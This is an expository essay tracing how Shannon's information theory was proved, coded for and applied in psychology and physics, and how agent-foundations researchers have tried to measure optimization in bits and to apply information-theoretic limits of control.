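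The probability theorist Joseph Doob reviewed the 1948 paper for other mathematicians. In his review, reprinted in the American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016), he summarised the definitions and mentioned the noisy-channel theorem in one sentence, as an example of how Shannon treats noise, with no indication that the result was surprising. He called the discussion "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical" and doubted whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". As reprinted, the review also gives the capacity formula as W log (P + N)/P, with the signal power P in the denominator instead of the noise power N, which would mean that a stronger signal carries less information.

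When Norbert Wiener reviewed the book that Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949, he turned after a few sentences to the human brain and to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules. Competent people had told Pierce that Wiener wrongly thought he already knew what Shannon had done, and so never found out. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the fact that Wiener's own work contains no coding theorem.

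The book did more than the paper to make the theory famous, and Anta considers Weaver's part in this decisive. Weaver (1949) also explained the theory in *Scientific American*. He divided communication into three problems: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the meaning, and how effectively the meaning influences the recipient. Shannon had solved only the first, but Weaver argued that Shannon's work also mattered for the other two, and even for translating between languages. Many people therefore learned of the theory as a promising approach to meaning, which Shannon had deliberately left out.

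Probability theorists took longer to be impressed. In his preface to a Russian translation of Shannon, Andrey Kolmogorov recalled that at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, his American colleagues thought his interest in Shannon somewhat exaggerated because they saw the work as more technique than mathematics (quoted in Levashkin, Alexandrov and Guzmán-Arenas, 2020, *Kolmogorov's Legacy*). Kolmogorov added that Shannon had left the rigorous proof of difficult cases to his successors but had amazingly accurate mathematical intuition.

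### What the mathematicians added

Shannon's method of compression relies on long messages having predictable statistics. He claimed that they do for all ergodic sources, but proved it only when the letters are independent or when each letter depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. English fits neither case, because a name on the first page of a novel makes the same name likelier 200 pages later. In 1953 Brockway McMillan, also of Bell Labs, closed this gap by proving the claim for every ergodic source that has a finite alphabet and statistics that don't change over time. He showed that if a long message of n symbols has probability p, then (1/n) log₂(1/p) is almost certainly close to the entropy H.

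Amiel Feinstein gave the first rigorous proof of the noisy-channel theorem in 1954, without using random lists of codewords. He started with one codeword and reserved for it a set of blocks that would almost certainly include the one received. He then kept adding codewords, each with its own set of blocks, until no more would fit. He showed that, for blocks of n digits and a channel capacity of C, this process always produces at least about 2 to the power nC codewords. The chance of error is small for every codeword on his list, whereas Shannon had shown only that it was small on average.

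Aleksandr Khinchin, a Soviet probability theorist, rebuilt the whole theory with full proofs in papers published in 1953 and 1956. He also covered channels with memory, in which how a digit is transmitted depends on the digits sent shortly before it.

Shannon's result about rates above capacity was also weaker than it needed to be. Suppose an engineer sends 0.6 bits per use over the channel that flips 11% of its digits and has a capacity of 0.5. Shannon had proved that at least 0.1 bits per use remain uncertain, which is a sixth of the message. A code that delivered five blocks in six perfectly and lost the sixth entirely would satisfy that bound. In 1957 Jacob Wolfowitz ruled out such codes for long blocks by proving that, at every rate above capacity, the chance of decoding a block correctly falls towards zero as the blocks get longer.

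The proofs took about nine years. They did not change the formulas for entropy or capacity, so engineers who had trusted Shannon in 1948 did not have to redo their calculations. Pierce says the first steps towards convincing mathematicians came with the 1953 papers.

### Why the proof gives no usable decoder

A random list of 2⁴⁵⁰ codewords is too long to store, but Peter Elias of MIT removed that obstacle in 1955 by showing that linear codes do as well on average as completely random ones (Costello and Forney, *Channel Coding*, 2006). In a linear code, each transmitted digit records whether the sum of certain message digits is even or odd, so an encoder that turns 450-digit messages into 1,000-digit blocks needs a table of only 450,000 zeros and ones.

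Decoding remained impractical. The most reliable decoder chooses the codeword closest to the received block, and finding it by checking every codeword takes about 2ᵏ steps for a message of k binary digits. For 100 digits, a machine that checked a billion codewords a second would need about 40 trillion years. Shorter codes are easy to search but unreliable at rates near capacity, so engineers had to find long codes that had enough structure to decode quickly and kept most of the advantages of random codes.

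### From Reed–Solomon codes to turbo codes

Engineers measure a code's distance from Shannon's limit in decibels (dB) of signal power above the theoretical minimum. The scale is logarithmic, so 3 dB is about twice the power and 10 dB is ten times. Sending bits with no code takes 7.8 dB more than the minimum, or six times the power, at an error rate of one in 100,000 bits.

For about two decades, most researchers looked for codes guaranteed to correct any errors up to a fixed number. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published the most useful of these in 1960. A Reed–Solomon encoder uses the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends the polynomial's values at many points. The version on the Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, sends 255 bytes for every 223 bytes of message. Two different polynomials with 223 coefficients can agree at no more than 222 points, so the encodings of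 any two different messages differ in at least 33 bytes. The receiver can therefore correct any 16 wrong bytes, and it finds them by algebra instead of a search. Compact discs also use Reed–Solomon codes, which cope well with scratches because a byte with eight wrong bits counts as only one error.

This code would fail by itself on the 11% channel. A byte of eight bits arrives intact only 39% of the time, so about 155 of the 255 bytes would be wrong. Voyager's engineers therefore added a second code, whose check digits depend on a sliding window of recent message digits. Its decoder uses Andrew Viterbi's method to correct most of the errors, and the Reed–Solomon code corrects the bursts of errors that remain. This combination became a NASA standard and came within about 2.5 dB of the limit.

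In 1971 some specialists thought coding theory was finished. At a workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon gave a talk that people remember as "coding is dead", and compared coding theorists to rats that had spent too long in a crowded pen. Irwin Jacobs held up an integrated circuit and called it the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men were right. There was little left to gain from the algebraic approach, but by 2006 electronics had become about a million times faster.

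A better method was already in print. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had published low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in the early 1960s. Each check in such a code covers only a few digits, and each digit belongs to only a few checks. Suppose every check requires five digits to have an even sum and every digit belongs to three checks, which leaves 0.4 message bits per digit. On the 11% channel, the decoder starts with an 89% chance that a received 0 is correct. For each check, it works out from the other four digits what this digit ought to be, and that prediction is right with probability

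(1 + 0.78⁴)/2 = 0.685.

The chance that the digit is 0 rises to 99% if all three checks predict 0, and falls to 44% if all three predict 1, so 1 is now more likely. The decoder does this for every digit, then repeats the process with the improved estimates. The work in each round is proportional to the block's length, so it is practical to decode blocks of many thousands of digits.

Computers of the 1960s were too slow for Gallager's codes, and people largely forgot them for more than 30 years. Costello and Forney find the early neglect easy to understand but can't easily explain why it lasted into the 1990s. Michael Tanner's 1981 paper generalising the codes was also neglected. Researchers knew how far they were from Shannon's limit, but that did not help them notice a method that could nearly reach it.

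Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. A turbo encoder sends the message with two sets of check digits, one that a simple encoder computes from the message and another that it computes from a shuffled copy. Two decoders then take turns improving their estimates of the message, each using what the other has just worked out. The code came within 0.7 dB of the limit, and many specialists said there must be a 3 dB mistake, but several laboratories confirmed the result within a year. David MacKay (Donald MacKay's son) and Daniel Spielman then independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's, and later researchers improved them by including some digits in many more checks than others.

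| Scheme | Date | Distance from the limit | Power used, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA standard | 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Improved LDPC code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

The LDPC figure is measured against a slightly more lenient limit, the one for signals with only two levels. The turbo code is 0.5 dB from that limit. Reaching the LDPC figure also requires blocks of ten million digits. In theory, a similar code with blocks of unlimited length would come within 0.0045 dB of the limit.

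These codes worked, but nobody had proved that they reached capacity on a channel like the 11% one. Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, introduced in 2009, came with such a proof and a fast decoder (Rengaswamy 2015, *On Cyclic Polar Codes and the Burst Erasure Performance of Spatially-Coupled LDPC*). David Forney had proved in 1966 that pairs of codes like NASA's could approach capacity with a manageable amount of computation, but practical versions fell well short of it.

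Polar codes are easiest to understand on a channel that loses half its digits and shows the receiver which ones are missing. To send two digits u and v, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if not) and then v. The receiver needs both transmissions to recover u, so u is lost 75% of the time. Once the receiver knows u, either transmission is enough to recover v, so v is lost only 25% of the time. Repeating this step on pairs of pairs gives loss rates of 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many repetitions, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the nearly perfect ones make up half of the total, which is the channel's capacity. The sender puts the message in the nearly perfect positions and fills the others with digits the receiver already knows.

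The separation is slow. Rengaswamy designed a standard polar code with blocks of 256 symbols for a channel that erases half of them, and allowed up to one block in ten to fail. Its rate was only 0.328, compared with the limit of 0.5. Shorter blocks have been the main subject of research on polar codes since 2009.

### What engineers gained before they could reach the limit

Long before turbo codes, Shannon's limit kept people from wasting effort on impossible designs. Pierce compared it to the laws of thermodynamics and wrote that ingenious people no longer invented the coding equivalent of perpetual-motion machines. Engineers could also use the limit to calculate how much was left to gain. With unlimited bandwidth and an error rate of one bit in 100,000, a code can reduce the power needed by at most 11.2 dB, a factor of 13, compared with sending the bits uncoded. Even part of that saving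 can matter a great deal for a spacecraft. When the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open, engineers reprogrammed its computers with a more elaborate code and saved 10.2 dB.

Telephone modems show a similar delay. Shannon's formula gives about 29,900 bits a second for a clean 3,000-hertz telephone line. According to Costello and Forney, the first international modem standard to use coding, in 1986, ran at 9,600 bits a second, and the 1994 standard reached 28,800. Real lines vary, and the later modems could use slightly more than 3,000 hertz, but an engineer in 1948 could have roughly predicted the maximum speed.

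Pierce and his colleagues had expected to get designs from the theory by "turning a mathematical crank", but this usually didn't work on serious problems. They got what he called wisdom rather than knowledge. Some of the best compression schemes of the time owed little to the theorems. Colour television, for instance, saves bandwidth because the eye can't resolve fine detail in colour, and Shannon's theory gives no way to discover that.

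Researchers also couldn't tell from the limit which codes to study. A code that must correct every pattern of 110 errors in 1,000 digits needs codewords that differ in at least 221 places, which lowers its rate. Shannon's random codes correct nearly all such patterns. Researchers who wanted guaranteed correction were therefore solving a harder problem than Shannon had posed, and their codes never approached capacity, even on simple channels like the one with 11% errors.

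### The bandwagon

While engineers were still looking for codes, other scientists were already applying the theory to biology, linguistics and economics. Shannon responded in 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon" (reproduced in full in Effros and Poor's *Shannon's Work and Its Legacy*). He wrote that information theory had perhaps grown in importance "beyond its actual accomplishments", and that its popularity could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words didn't solve all their problems.

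Shannon expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields, but he insisted that each application would need the "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". His example was the idea that a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder. No theorem can establish that, so researchers have to test it in many different situations. He also asked information theorists to publish fewer and better papers.

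Shannon's warning applies to anyone who hopes to get a theory of agents by relabeling an agent's parts with terms from information theory. Engineers had already checked that the channel model fits a telephone line, but calling a person a channel doesn't show that it fits a person.

### Reaction times in bits

The theory's most promising early test outside engineering was in psychology. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick published an experiment with ten small lamps and ten keys, one under each finger. When a lamp lit up, the person pressed the matching key as quickly as possible. Hick varied the number n of lamps in use and found that the average reaction time grew with the logarithm of n + 1, by about 0.15 seconds per bit. He added one to n because the person also had to decide whether any lamp had lit. The formula gives roughly 0.15 seconds for one lamp, 0.30 for three and 0.45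 for seven.

Hick also encouraged people to respond faster, even if they made more mistakes. The information they transmitted, by Shannon's measure for noisy channels, fell roughly in line with the time they took. A year later Ray Hyman made some signals more frequent than others, and average reaction times followed the entropy of the signals instead of their number. The human mind began to look like a channel with a measurable rate, and these results were much better evidence that Shannon's theory applied to psychology than a borrowed vocabulary was.

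The rate depended on the signals and on how people had to respond. In 1959 J. A. Leonard replaced the lamps with vibrations under the fingertips and asked people to press with whichever finger they felt vibrate. Going from two possible fingers to eight hardly changed their reaction times, although it added two bits. Long practice can also flatten the slope of reaction time against bits. Memory doesn't have a fixed capacity in bits either. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits, which is 23 bits. At about ten bits per word, the same capacity would hold only two or three random words, but people can repeat about five.

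Nelson writes in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* that applications in psychology declined within a couple of decades. Pierce was scornful as early as 1961. Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016) quotes his complaint that much of the work was "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas".

In 2003, R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had worked on the theory in its early years, explained the decline. His main reason was that Shannon's symbols are interchangeable. An engineer can swap the codewords for two equally common letters and nothing changes, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. But the signals in a psychological experiment have structure. If lamps are matched to keys in a scrambled order instead of left to right, people respond more slowly, though the number of bits is the same. According to Nelson, Luce also pointed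 out that it is hard to measure how uncertain people feel, and hard to connect their uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

Luce's explanation is the most useful evidence here for anyone who wants to formalise agency. The telephone company could leave interpretation to its subscribers, but psychology had to explain it as part of its subject. Goals seem to be like the lamps and keys, because replacing an agent's goal with another of the same probability changes what the agent does. A theory that included the structure Shannon's left out might do better. UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (2024) announced a talk that revisited Luce's argument using representations of meaning.

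### Jaynes and statistical physics

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes found a lasting use for Shannon's formula in statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. His method is called maximum entropy, and Luce noted that a 1989 volume on its uses had no chapter on psychology.

Jaynes asked which probabilities to assign to the states of a system when one knows only a few averages. His rule was to choose, from all the distributions that match those averages, the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would assume something the data don't support. Suppose a molecule can have 0, 1 or 2 units of energy, and its average energy is 4/7 of a unit. Many distributions have that average, including these three:

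| Probability of 0 units | Probability of 1 unit | Probability of 2 units | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 0.86 |
| 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1.38 |

The bottom row has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the same average energy. Each extra unit of energy halves the probability. Physicists already knew this exponential pattern as Boltzmann's law, in which temperature sets the ratio between successive probabilities. The encyclopedia article *Information Theory* explains that Jaynes derived the standard distributions of statistical mechanics by maximizing entropy for given averages, such as energy and volume. In his view, this made statistical mechanics a branch of statistical inference.

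Many physicists disliked that conclusion. They thought entropy was a property of the gas, like its volume, while Jaynes thought it depended on what somebody knew about the gas. They also thought the distribution of molecular energies had to be found by experiment. *Entropy?* (Toffoli, 2016) describes a 1961 seminar at MIT where Myron Tribus presented a derivation of thermodynamics based on information theory. Students of the thermodynamicist Joseph Keenan tried to refute it, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot declared, "Everyone knows that Shannon's derivation is in error."

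If Mandelbrot meant the derivation of entropy from axioms, his objection would have weakened Jaynes's case more than Shannon's. Shannon didn't need the axioms because he had the coding theorems. Jaynes had no such theorem about gases, and used the axioms to argue that entropy is the right measure of ignorance. Defenders of Jaynes's rule answer that it gives the best starting point for prediction but doesn't guarantee the true distribution. If an experiment contradicts the prediction, the physicist has learned that some relevant fact was missing and can add it.

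That answer makes the rule hard to refute, but physicists could test its predictions because they could measure temperatures and energies. The early successes also came in a field that already had the correct distributions, so Jaynes mostly gave a new justification for known results. The method has since become a standard tool of statistical inference. The argument about what entropy means in physics continues, and Toffoli's paper is an attempt to settle it.

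### The part that was fast

In 1948, an engineer who had measured a line's error rate could work out its capacity the same day. Doob's doubts, the missing proofs and the lack of good codes didn't affect the answer. Shannon's theory succeeded quickly only in this respect. Practical codes had to wait for much cheaper electronics and a decoding method that his paper didn't contain, and researchers in each field outside communication had to show again that his measure was useful.

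If a theory of agency developed on the same schedule, designers could soon learn which guarantees are impossible but wait decades for a practical way to obtain the possible ones. For the AI systems of the next few years, most of the theory's help would have to come from its impossibility results.

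## Whether optimization can be measured in bits

An impossibility result must limit some quantity. For agents, the most likely quantity is optimization, which in agent foundations means steering the world into states that would rarely arise on their own. In 2000, two control theorists proved a limit on something close to optimization, and since 2008 researchers have tried to measure optimization in bits. This work is probably the closest a theory of agency has come to repeating what Shannon did.

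### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed the best-known count in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nobody is optimizing. The score is then

optimization power = −log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached).

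If all outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, that probability is the share of them that are at least as good. An outcome in the top 1/1024 therefore scores 10 bits, and the second best of eight scores 2.

Yudkowsky treats the score as a degree of surprise. A 30-bit outcome would greatly surprise someone who believed no optimizer was present, so it is strong evidence for one. One reader of the essay pointed out that if every optimizer that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

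The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose somebody wants ten switches on and ends up with all ten on:

| Chance that each switch is on without any optimizing | Score for all ten on |
|---|---|
| 89% | 1.7 bits |
| 50% | 10 bits |
| 11% | 31.8 bits |

The ranking matters just as much. If each switch has an even chance of being on, and the outcome is nine on with the last one off, the score could be any of these:

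| What the optimizer wants | Outcomes at least as good, out of 1,024 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As many switches on as possible | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| The first switch on, whatever the others do | 512 | 1 bit |
| All ten on, with every other outcome equally bad | 1,024 | 0 bits |
| Exactly this pattern | 1 | 10 bits |

Any outcome gets the highest possible score if one picks the ranking afterwards, as the bottom row shows. Yudkowsky discusses this problem using 30 coin flips that look random but could be exactly the pattern some mind wanted. His answer is that assuming a mind has to make the whole description of events shorter. Stating a patternless string as somebody's goal takes about 30 binary digits, as many as reporting the flips, so the assumption saves nothing. Assuming a mind does shorten the description when the goal is short to state and predicts a lot.

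Nobody has a similar test for choosing the baseline. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a defender of the score says it was meant only to measure how much optimization has happened, as length measures how long an object is, and not to define optimization. A critic replies that length seems to belong to the object, whereas this score depends on somebody's beliefs about what would otherwise happen. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the baseline has to include how hard things are in each place. But that is close to what the score was supposed to measure, and the critic concludes that choosing the default probabilities is "the entire problem".

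The score also doesn't measure the resources a system uses. A program that tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best one scores roughly 10 bits, and so does a person who works out an equally good answer immediately. In *how to measure optimisation power*, a discussion on the same site, one participant answers this kind of criticism by saying that the score already reflects resource use, because a system that wastes all its time achieves nothing and scores zero. That is true, but the score still doesn't distinguish between two systems that succeed equally well using different amounts of resources.

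Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to aim for. Shannon's channel capacity is also an ideal, but engineers could calculate it for real communication lines.

### What a list of axioms gives

Could axioms settle the matter? *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, begins as Shannon's axioms do, with the properties that a good measure ought to have. It replaces the ranking with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, so that the size of an improvement counts as well as its direction. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The requirements come to this:

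1. The measure changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
2. It stays the same if one multiplies all the utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them, because neither change affects any choice.
3. It is zero if an action leaves expected utility where it was, and it rises whenever expected utility rises.
4. The score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is the average of log₂(1/p).

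Only expected utility, with some rule for fixing its zero point and unit, meets all four axioms. Unlike Shannon's axioms, which led to a formula that few engineers had used, these lead back to the quantity that the search started from.

One reader disputed the third requirement with an example. Somebody who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a stranger, and the job pays more. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to carry out. Another reader replied that one may want to give credit only for useful effort. The first reader was using "optimization" to mean difficulty and the second to mean benefit, and no list of axioms can establish which one people mean.

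Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up the averaging. In his version, the score of an action is the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would do at least as well, with the size of the change given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take one switch that has an even chance of being on, and an action that raises the chance to 89%. Garrabrant's score is

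0.89 × log₂(0.89/0.5) + 0.11 × log₂(0.11/0.5) = 0.50 bits.

Yudkowsky's score for the same action averages 0.89 bits, since it gives 1 bit when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. But doing nothing would average 0.5 bits by luck, whereas Garrabrant's score for doing nothing is zero. Garrabrant's score, however, is not defined for single outcomes.

The two measures agree when there are many switches. If 1,000 such switches end up with 890 on, and more is better, about 2⁻⁵⁰⁵ of the possible patterns are at least as good, so Yudkowsky's score is about 505 bits, or 0.50 per switch. Long sequences gave entropy its meaning in much the same way. But this count only shows how unlikely it is to do so well by chance. Shannon's number was useful because it set a limit, and this count sets no limit on what a clever design could do with the switches.

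*Optimisation Measures* ends with two doubts about the analogy. Utility may already be the right quantity, and looking for a measure that resembles information theory, without a clear use for it, may put form over substance. Shannon's low opinion of his axioms supports the second doubt.

### Convergence in place of a baseline

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) avoids the baseline by looking at what a system does from many starting points. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. In his example, which John Wentworth borrows in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), builders turn piles of lumber into a house, and they still finish it if somebody moves the lumber ten feet to the left halfway through.

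A less familiar case is how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar, which Wentworth describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and tumbles into a random new direction when the concentration falls. If someone drops a sugar cube anywhere in a tray of these bacteria, they soon gather round it.

Flint's definition treats luck differently from Yudkowsky's score. Somebody who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million has hit a 24-bit target by Yudkowsky's score. They would almost certainly lose if the draw were repeated, so by Flint's definition no optimization has occurred. Flint's definition also covers things that people don't usually think of as having aims. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any side, while a satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a different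 orbit.

Flint therefore needs neither a baseline nor a preference ordering, but his definition gives a yes or no instead of a number. Someone still has to choose the target states and decide which disturbances count. For example, the builders can cope if lumber is moved but not if a fire burns all of it.

### Utility as the length of a description

Convergence doesn't describe how a system chooses between gambles. A system choosing between a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 60% chance of a better one must account for how much better the second outcome is, which is why theories of agents usually use utilities. Wentworth found a way to express the goals of such a system in bits.

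His derivation takes a few lines. Given a utility u(x) for each outcome x, define a probability

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to one. The best code for a source with these probabilities gives outcome x a codeword of log₂(1/Q(x)) digits. Substituting the definition gives

length of the codeword for x = log₂ Z − u(x).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of utility makes the codeword one bit shorter. Maximizing expected utility therefore also minimizes the expected length of a description of the world in a code designed for Q.

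The four-letter source from 1948 shows this in whole numbers. Treat the letters as outcomes with these utilities, for which Z = 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 16 and log₂ Z = 4:

| Outcome | Utility | Q | Codeword | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

Suppose an agent can choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 89% and D with probability 11%. The gamble has an expected utility of 2.78, against 2 for B, and an expected description length of 1.22 digits, against 2 for B. Both comparisons favour the gamble by 0.78.

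Wentworth then splits the expected length into the entropy of the outcome and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q. For the gamble, that is 0.50 + 0.72 = 1.22. He interprets the split as two aims, making the world more predictable and making it look like the model Q. Maximizing utility amounts to making the world resemble Q as closely as possible only if the entropy can't change. An agent that could choose freely would make A certain, for a length of 1, rather than reproduce Q's mixture of all four letters, which has a length of 1.75. Wentworth argues that one can always arrange for the entropy to be fixed, either because thermodynamics fixes the total entropy or because the description can include extra variables that the agent doesn't care about.

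The result is correct, but it doesn't provide a measure of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of bits changes with the scale of the utilities. If the four outcomes have utilities 6, 4, 2 and 2 instead, the agent makes all the same choices, but the gamble now beats B by 1.56 bits. Shannon's bits aren't arbitrary in this way, because changing units can't halve the number of digits needed to send a message.

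Daniel Kokotajlo raised another problem with Wentworth's essay. Some utilities, such as a count of paperclips, have no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero digits. Wentworth replied that the difficulty disappears when there are finitely many outcomes. Otherwise every outcome needs infinitely many digits, but we can still say that one needs, for instance, three fewer than another, even though nobody could send either description.

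Another reader imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which somebody hates a quarter, picked at random, and likes the rest. Moving the world from a hated state to a liked one may matter enormously to that person, yet specifying one liked state still takes 99.58 bits, compared with 100 for a state from the whole set. Wentworth's equation still holds, because its code can make the liked states' labels as much shorter as the utilities require. But the example shows that people can get what they want without the world being confined to a small set of states.

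The equation also doesn't show that a system contains the model Q, or any model. Whatever happens, one can choose a code that gives it a short label, much as one can choose a ranking to suit a pattern of switches. Wentworth hoped to prove next that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has a model of the world and searches through plans. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to whoever proved such a theorem first.

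### What a controller gains by looking

Control theory, the engineering of devices such as thermostats and autopilots, has a theorem that limits what designs can achieve. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave a fuller proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). They compare a blind controller, which acts without information about the system's current state, with one that measures that state before acting. Both are meant to reduce the system's entropy, making its final state more predictable than its initial one.

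Write X for the state at the start, X′ for the state at the end, and C for the controller's action. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any single action could achieve blind, whatever the starting probabilities. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

Each bit of information about the initial state that goes into the action thus raises the limit by one bit.

The proof uses an observer who sees only which action the controller took. For this observer, the initial state has entropy H(X|C) on average. The action applies the same rule to every state that remains possible, as a blind controller's action would, so it can lower that entropy by at most B. The final state's entropy is therefore at least H(X|C) − B for this observer, and no smaller for somebody who doesn't know the action. Subtracting this bound from H(X) gives the limit, which is B plus the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|C).

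In the simplest example, the system is one fair bit, which the controller may flip or leave alone. Flipping only swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1, so B is 0 and a blind controller cannot reduce the entropy. If a sensor misreads the bit 11% of the time, the bit and its reading share 0.50 bits of information, as the input and output of the 11% channel do, so no policy can remove more than 0.50 bits of entropy. The controller reaches this limit by flipping the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit then ends up as 0 unless the sensor was wrong, so it is 0 with probability 89% and 1 with probability 11%, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.50.

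A controller that could set the bit to 0 would remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Information is valuable here only because the available actions can't remove uncertainty by themselves.

Touchette and Lloyd also analyze a controller that pushes a quantity back towards zero. Its sensor shows the true deviation plus Gaussian noise. If the noise is as powerful as the deviation, subtracting the whole reading achieves nothing, because it replaces the deviation with the sensor's noise. Subtracting half the reading removes half a bit, the most possible with this sensor. For deviation power P and noise power N, the best fraction of the reading to subtract is P/(P + N), which removes ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits. Shannon's formula for a noisy telephone line gives the same number of bits per measurement.

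For a harder test they simulated the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, in which each value x gives the next as r × x × (1 − x). At r = 3.7825, small differences between two starting values grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. Without a sensor, a controller can't stop the uncertainty in x from growing by 0.59 bits a step, so holding x near a target requires a sensor that supplies at least that much information per step. The limit held in simulations of about 10,000 trajectories for each target. A standard method for controlling chaos came close to the limit when the sensor rounded its readings, but fell well short of it when the sensor had Gaussian noise.

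### Where the limit says little

The fair bit is a favourable case. Suppose instead that the bit starts as 1 only 11% of the time. The same sensor still supplies 0.21 bits of information about it. But when the reading is 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and when the reading is 0, the bit is almost certainly 0 already, so no policy lowers the entropy. Shannon's theorem guarantees that some code uses nearly all of a channel's capacity, but Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't guarantee that some policy uses nearly all of a sensor's information.

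The limit can also be far too generous, because B covers every possible set of starting probabilities. Suppose a vault contains 1,000 randomly set switches and a reset button that works only after somebody enters a 50-digit binary password. A controller that doesn't know the password will almost never open the vault. One that does can turn off every switch, so 50 bits of information let it remove 1,000 bits of entropy. But under some starting probabilities, the password is always the one that the blind controller enters, so B is already 1,000 bits. The limit of 1,050 bits is therefore correct, but it doesn't show how much the controller's success depended on knowing the password.

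Another problem is that the version of the theorem for repeated actions is very weak, according to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019). It adds up the information used at each step, but guarantees only that some strategy obeys the resulting limit, because the sum omits the connections between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd postponed the study of controllers that remember, learn and adapt, and most of what people call agents do all three.

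Engineers have nonetheless found uses for the approach. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar limit on physical entropy when feedback is repeated, and limits on how well a cell can control the numbers of its molecules with a given number of signals. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to cost functions more general than entropy, and applies a related theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

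Agent foundations uses the theorem in reverse, to infer how much information a system uses from how much entropy it removes. If a system removes more entropy than B, its actions must carry at least as much information about the state of its surroundings as the excess. This is one of the few proved links between what a system achieves and what it must in some sense know. Wentworth said on AXRP that researchers will recognise the right concepts of optimization and world model by the simple relations between them, as Newton could with F = ma. This inequality is a candidate for such a relation, though having information about the surroundings is much less than having a model of them.

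### Low entropy is not the same as a good outcome

Suppose the fair bit controls a valve, so that 0 keeps it closed and 1 opens it, flooding the building. The controller that flips the bit when the sensor reads 1 keeps the building dry 89% of the time. A controller that flips it when the sensor reads 0 floods the building 89% of the time but removes exactly as much entropy. By this standard, Touchette and Lloyd count a sensor that is always wrong as optimal, just like a perfect one, because it also leaves no uncertainty about the bit.

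The 2000 paper says that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, but that the ability to limit entropy "is a prerequisite to control". Yudkowsky had his own reason for keeping a ranking of outcomes. If the world's survival depends on one switch whose position is unknown, forcing it into the right position releases one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The total entropy hasn't fallen, but only the switch's position matters to anyone.

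Replacing entropy with expected utility and keeping the rest of the theorem is an obvious repair, but it makes the theorem trivial. Suppose the valve has a utility of 1 when closed and 0 when open. The most a blind action can gain from any starting point is 1, by closing a valve that is certainly open. No controller can gain more, however much information it has, so the term I(X;C) is unnecessary. With the 11% sensor, the controller raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.89, a gain of 0.39, while the theorem would allow a gain of 1.50.

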